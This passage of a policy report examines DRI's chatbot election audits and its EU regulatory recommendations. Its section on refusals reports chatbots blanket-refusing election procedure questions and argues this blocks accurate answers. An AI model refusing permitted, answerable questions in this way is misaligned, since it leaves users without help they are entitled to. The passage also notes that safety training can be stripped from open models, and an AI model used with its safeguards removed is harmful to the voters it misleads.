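Google responded most clearly. It had already restricted Gemini's election answers in March, and after the first study it told Euronews that it had extended the restrictions to all the questions and languages DRI had used. The May test confirmed this. Microsoft sent Euronews a general statement about protecting elections. In May, Copilot refused every question in English and Portuguese but followed no clear pattern in other languages. OpenAI did not reply to Euronews, and its models continued to answer almost every question.

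The restrictions were less reliable than DRI's May results suggest. In August 2024, *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024), an analysis of 107,021 chatbot answers about German state elections for the NGO AlgorithmWatch, found that the chatbots' safeguards were still unreliable. Google objected that the researchers had used Gemini's programming interface, and said that the ordinary Gemini app blocked such questions as intended. Microsoft said it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems. AlgorithmWatch later reported that its work had made Microsoft Copilot's safeguards in German substantially more reliable.

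### Can an uncorrected error become disinformation?

DRI called the chatbots' errors misinformation in April 2024 and disinformation in June. It argued that a company that knows about false answers and fails to act "knowingly accepts the spread of false information", and that this implies a level of intention.

This argument has some merit. German criminal law, for example, can treat a result as intended if a person foresaw and accepted it. A company that has received a list of specific errors can't claim it didn't know about them, and the word "misinformation" makes continued neglect sound accidental.

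But disinformation requires an intent to deceive, and a company can accept that some answers will be wrong without wanting voters to believe them. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from telling Greeks that they needed to register. "Negligence" describes this better, or "recklessness" if the company understood the danger and ignored it. DRI's argument would also apply to a newspaper that is slow to print a correction, and few people would call that disinformation.

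The evidence of inaction was also weak. DRI collected its new data only six weeks after publishing the first study, and Microsoft had partly acted by then. DRI wrote that OpenAI seemed to have made no attempt to avoid the problem, but it noted in the same study that OpenAI had added a disclaimer to election answers, though it appeared only sometimes.

The change of word also caused confusion about whose intention was meant. DRI had accused companies, but Euronews reported that the chatbots themselves were "now intentionally spreading" disinformation. The Good Lobby (2024), a civil society group, had already described the first study's findings as "unintentional disinformation", which is a contradiction under the usual definitions. *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (Jang, McGregor and Neill, 2026) describes ChatGPT's election answers with a term philosophers use for talk that is indifferent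 to the truth, "bullshit". That fits a language model better than lying does. By November 2025 DRI had gone back to its original word, and its retrospective discusses chatbots' errors as misinformation.

### Refusing to answer

DRI wanted chatbots to stop answering questions about electoral procedure and link to the election authorities instead. It reasoned that voters who get no answer will look elsewhere, but may lose the chance to vote if they believe a wrong deadline.

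Refusals also block good answers. GPT-4o gave 38 acceptable answers out of 50 in May 2024, and a ban would have removed all of them. Some people who get a refusal will turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards or give up. A link to the right official page is therefore better than a bare refusal. DRI's proposal was sensible for the chatbots of 2024 on questions about registration and deadlines, which have official answers. It works less well for questions about parties, which no election authority can settle.

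For a while, companies had their chatbots refuse election questions, but they later largely dropped this approach. In *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Weinmann and Allen (2025) tested six chatbots before Germany's February 2025 election, again with Mercator's support. Gemini and Copilot refused every procedural question. By October 2025, DRI found that both were answering questions about elections again. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude becoming more willing to answer questions about the US midterms. DRI's report under the EU's disinformation code (Democracy Reporting International, 2026) still called for chatbots to send voters to official sources.

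### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The German audit found fewer serious errors. ChatGPT Turbo and Grok each gave two false or misleading answers out of 30 on voting procedures, ChatGPT 4.0 gave six and Perplexity ten. Weinmann and Allen put the rate at 16% in German and 7% in English, but these figures match the chatbots' totals only if refusals by Gemini and Copilot count as answers. Without the refusals, the rates are about 23% and 10%, so the published figure understates the risk to German voters asking in their own language.

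DRI had also recommended that chatbots refer people to voting advice applications, which compare a user's views with the parties' positions. *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (2025) compared the output of two AI versions of these applications with the positions that parties had given to Wahl-O-Mat, an established German application. One deviated from the parties' positions in 25% of cases and the other in more than half.

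Researchers tested chatbots much more heavily before the US midterms of November 2026:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.
- In a study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That study covered political news as well as voting procedure.
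- In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 12% of answers could have misled voters, and another 16% were accurate but left out something useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, but four other models managed only 61% to 66%.
- A study of seven chatbots in October found that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

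These audits used different questions and standards, so their error rates are not directly comparable with DRI's. Even so, the best chatbots have clearly improved. GPT-4o reached 76% in May 2024 on a test that accepted vague answers, while GPT-5.5 reached 89% on one that required complete answers. The 2024 scores don't show how current models perform, but DRI's finding that reliability depends heavily on the chatbot still holds.

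Chatbots may have become less neutral. In 2024, DRI found that they rarely recommended a party, and only softly when they did. When NPR tested five chatbots in 2026, four gave it lists of candidates to vote for.

Errors also matter more now. In June 2024, the Reuters Institute thought that low use of chatbots would limit the harm. By October 2026, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, according to a survey cited in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). The two journalists had six chatbots make more than 3,000 voter guides, covering every US county. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to identify which congressional district an address was in, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites the chatbots cited, which themselves appeared to be partly AI-generated.

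## Its recommendations to EU bodies and what became of them

Disinfo Radar's papers usually ended with recommendations. *What a Pixel Can Tell*, Böswald and Almeida Saab's 2022 report on image generators, has the longest list, with ten. Only one of these involved regulators, and the others were for AI developers, social media platforms, newsrooms and civil society groups. But DRI wanted some of the measures to be binding, which in Europe meant putting them into EU law.

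The main request was for a binding code of conduct requiring AI companies to authenticate content when a generator creates it. A developer would attach signed metadata or an invisible watermark to each picture. The forensic experts DRI interviewed doubted that visible watermarks would be enough, because people can crop them out.

Böswald and Almeida Saab also suggested that developers test their models in a "sandbox", a controlled setting where a regulator supervises and both sides learn what can go wrong. They wanted platforms to publish data on how they enforce their rules on manipulated media, since outsiders couldn't tell how much synthetic media was circulating.

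They asked code-hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face for a binding system that checks the "authenticity of content before distribution". This request is harder to make sense of, because these sites mostly distribute models and code, and users make the pictures later, often on their own computers. They may have meant that sites should refuse to host any model that doesn't mark its output, but someone who downloads an open model can often remove the marking step.

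In 2023, after testing open models, Giannaccini and Kleineidam asked for less. They wanted developers to check models for misuse before release and hosting sites to encourage safeguards. They also said "some regulation" of foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots and other products are built on, would be appropriate, but did not specify what kind.

DRI made its later requests outside Disinfo Radar. In the first chatbot study, it asked the Commission to demand the risk assessments companies had made before launching their chatbots.

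Two more requests come from Nets4Dem's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), a draft on the Commission's plan of the same name for protecting democracy. Nets4Dem is a network of organisations working on democracy. They wrote the text collectively, and members had five days in February 2025 to amend it before it went to the Commission. The section on disinformation has no named author, but DRI probably drafted much of it, since it describes DRI's work on TikTok accounts, continues with "our social media monitoring" and cites mostly DRI papers.

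| Request | Where DRI made it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication of AI content at creation, under binding rules | Disinfo Radar, 2022 | Partly met |
| Safety checks by code-hosting sites | Disinfo Radar, 2022 | Not met |
| Trials under a regulator's supervision | Disinfo Radar, 2022 | Partly met |
| Enforcement data from platforms | Disinfo Radar, 2022 | Partly met |
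| Testing of models before release | Disinfo Radar, 2023 | Partly met |
| Some regulation of foundation models | Disinfo Radar, 2023 | Met |
| Commission to request chatbot risk assessments | Chatbot study, 2024 | Partly met |
| Code for general-purpose AI to cover social and informational risks | Nets4Dem draft, 2025 | Partly met |
| Clear guidance on researchers' access to public data | Nets4Dem draft, 2025 | Not met by November 2025 |

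### Marking synthetic content

The AI Act now comes close to meeting DRI's main request from 2022. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older ones had until 2 December.

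The extra four months come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026. Its drafters considered a longer grace period before shortening it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Other labelling duties were not delayed and have applied since August. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lists clear labels for deepfakes and for AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

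DRI had asked for a binding code and an open standard for the whole industry. The EU has made the transparency duty binding, but the code, published in June 2026, is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to combine several methods, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). DRI's forensic experts had recommended a similar approach.

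Google announced that it would sign in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) points to the company's watermark, SynthID, and to C2PA, an industry standard for provenance that DRI had described in 2022.

The common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Until then, a newsroom may need a different tool for each company's mark. The duty has covered the older generators for only a few days, so it is too early to judge the results.

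### Rules for the models themselves

The AI Act sets obligations for general-purpose models and requires risk assessments for those that pose systemic risks. This satisfies DRI's request for "some regulation", which was so broad that almost any rule would have met it. The Act only partly covers testing before release. A small model like Zephyr, which wrote harmful texts when DRI asked it to, is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The Act also has broad exemptions for open models, so the developers DRI was most worried about have the fewest duties.

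The Act also provides for sandboxes, but the Omnibus gave national authorities until August 2027 to set them up, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That deadline is almost five years after DRI asked for supervised trials, and image generators have long been available to the public.

The Nets4Dem draft recommended that the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover hallucinations, hate speech, bias and the effect of models on elections, as well as extreme risks such as cyber-attacks. The final code, from July 2025, mentions democratic processes. But European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) notes that specific risks to democracy appear only under "harmful manipulation", which the code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

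The errors DRI counted in 2024 don't fit under that heading, because a chatbot that invents a registration deadline isn't strategically distorting anything. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network that DRI works with, wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections, as in the DSA. It also complained that civil society groups made up only 11% of the participants in the drafting, while nearly half came from industry.

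This code is also voluntary. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the AI Act.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence how people vote. EPD considers this too narrow, because it is hard to prove the intention behind a tool with many uses, such as a deepfake generator. The Omnibus has also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

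### Platforms and their data

DRI based its request about chatbots on Article 34 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms and search engines to cover "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" in their risk assessments. Article 34(3) lets the Commission ask for the documents behind an assessment. This legal basis worked for Microsoft's Copilot, which was built into the Bing search engine, but was weaker for ChatGPT, which in 2024 was mainly a standalone product.

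Before DRI made its request, the Commission had asked several companies how they were dealing with hallucinations. It is hard to tell whether the Commission also obtained the pre-launch assessments, because it mostly informs the public about its cases through press releases. Companies have at least published their first risk reports under the DSA.

In *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy*, an April 2025 DRI brief on Germany's election, Alvarado Rincón calls these reports disappointing. They contain little data on whether the companies' measures worked and almost nothing on the risks of platform design. Because of this gap, DRI's 2022 request for enforcement data counts as only partly met. Civitates, a group of European foundations, paid for the brief.

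The Commission's 2024 election guidelines are more specific. They suggest how platforms can reduce the risks of generative AI and encourage them to give researchers more data than the DSA requires. But platforms may choose other methods, and the guidelines set no benchmarks for success.

The EU's disinformation code became part of the DSA framework in 2025, and auditors now have to check every year whether platforms keep their commitments. But the platforms dropped 31% of their commitments during the change, including 64% of those that supported fact-checkers.

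DRI itself had the most trouble with data access. Article 40(12) of the DSA entitles researchers to publicly accessible platform data "without undue delay". DRI's 2025 retrospective, *Access or Exit Democracy?*, reports that Meta took about a month and a half to answer a request. Meta's tool doesn't let researchers download the comments under public posts. TikTok's tool lets them test small samples, but they ultimately receive only aggregated results that the company has reviewed.

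DRI applied to X for data access in April 2024, and seven months later it had received neither access nor a clear answer. DRI sued in Berlin, hoping to get real-time data for the German election of February 2025. The court ultimately denied the request, after the election was over. But its ruling probably helps other researchers more than the data would have, because it recognised that researchers have a right to such data and can enforce it in national courts, not only in the country where a platform has its headquarters.

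The EU adopted more detailed rules on data access in 2025, but they cover data that isn't public. The Nets4Dem draft had asked for guidance on public data, and in November 2025 DRI was still complaining that the DSA didn't define the term.

### Agreement or influence?

Several of these rules match what DRI asked for, but the dates suggest that many were already being prepared. The DSA's text was practically settled when the image report came out, and the act came into force within months. The sandbox was already part of the Commission's approach, as Böswald and Almeida Saab note. Their interviewees included Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer at the Commission, so DRI may have taken this idea from the Commission and then recommended it back.

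Hallucinations are the clearest example. When DRI published its first chatbot study, the Commission's draft election guidelines had already warned that invented information could mislead voters, and the study quotes that warning.

DRI's timing and access are reasons to think it had some influence. In 2022 an expert told DRI that the proposed EU laws didn't mention text-to-image generation because the technology was new and officials needed more evidence, which DRI's report offered. DRI also co-chaired the working group on generative AI under the disinformation code and commented on the draft rules for data access. DRI says it took part in the code's Rapid Response System, which civil society groups and platforms use to coordinate during elections. Few conversations in such groups are publicly recorded, so DRI may have had more effect than the documents show.

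EU documents that cite Disinfo Radar are hard to find, and no provision is known to have come from it. Many other groups were asking for the same things, so if a shared request succeeded, nobody could say which group was responsible. DRI was one of many signatories to *A New European Shield for Democracy*, published by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), and by EPD's count, 66 organisations worked together on the Democracy Shield.

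The Shield that the Commission presented in November 2025 also did not quite match the Nets4Dem draft, which had put enforcement of the DSA and the AI Act first. As a follow-up, the Commission is preparing guidance on AI in elections and plans to encourage parties to make voluntary commitments. In *The European Democracy Shield* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the Shield as a first step. EU DisinfoLab was much less impressed and argued that applying the existing laws would be "a real shield".

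The press used DRI's work more visibly. Coda Story covered the image report, and Euronews and POLITICO covered the first chatbot study. In 2024 Almeida Saab wrote a report on generative AI for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, which suggests that the expertise outlasted the project. The OECD's incident entry on Stable Diffusion and DRI's first brief deal with the same model, which only means that both organisations had noticed the same problem.

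DRI's influence is easiest to trace where it reported a specific problem to the company responsible. Google extended Gemini's election restrictions after the first chatbot study. In 2024 and 2025, DRI reported 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates, and TikTok removed 78.9% of them. Neither result came from Disinfo Radar or required a new law, though the DSA may have made the companies more willing to act.

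### DRI's own verdict

By 2025 DRI's main concern had shifted from a lack of rules to weak enforcement. Its retrospective describes "significant gaps between legislative ambitions and practical enforcement" of the DSA. It cites a test in which the organisation Science Feedback reported 125 posts on X that clearly violated EU sanctions, and X removed one.

In Germany's election, regulators could do little at short notice. The Commission widened its existing investigation of X rather than opening a new case, asking for internal documents about the recommendation algorithm and ordering the company to preserve records of any changes. Alvarado Rincón considers such cases useful in the long run but too slow to fix anything before a vote. The German regulator rehearsed emergencies with the platforms, including a deepfake scenario. Alvarado Rincón also points out that the preparations concentrated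 on the largest platforms, although Telegram carries a lot of political content.

DRI criticises the AI Act for its ambiguous list of banned practices, for letting providers assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and for regulating open models too lightly. It welcomed the idea of simplifying EU digital law, which it found too complex, but feared that simplification would become a pretext for deregulation. The Omnibus partly confirmed this fear by postponing the high-risk rules by more than a year, but it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

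### Free expression and open models

Critics, including senior US officials, say these laws threaten free speech. Alvarado Rincón dismisses much of this as a "deliberate misuse of free speech arguments", but human rights groups have raised a similar concern. In 2022 Böswald and Almeida Saab reported that civil society organisations found the DSA's articles on risk too vague to meet international human rights standards. A platform that can be fined for ignoring a risk to "civic discourse", but doesn't know what the term covers, is safest deleting too much.

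One reply is that the DSA regulates systems and not individual statements, as the head of the German regulator put it. Another is that marking a picture as synthetic doesn't remove it. Both are good answers for most of what DRI requested, but they don't cover its 2022 call for "high penalties and the removal of offending content" when image generators fall below minimum standards, because DRI never defined "offending".

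DRI was, however, more cautious about labels than the EU has been. It asked platforms not to flag synthetic content by default, to avoid penalising harmless pictures, whereas the AI Act in principle requires a label on every deepfake, even a harmless one.

Alvarado Rincón also takes the danger of censorship more seriously than her remark about free speech suggests, warning that governments could abuse their power to flag illegal content and order its removal. A Romanian court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election partly because of a campaign on TikTok, and she criticises the court for not proposing any measure of how much manipulation makes a vote unfair.

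The other objection is that regulation holds back developers, which is the reason Meta gave for not signing the code for general-purpose AI. This objection has some force for open models, because companies use them to save money and keep their data private, and small developers can least afford long safety assessments. Requiring tests before release also would not stop anyone from removing a model's safety training afterwards. The model that performed worst in Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia's 2026 comparison had lost its safety training.
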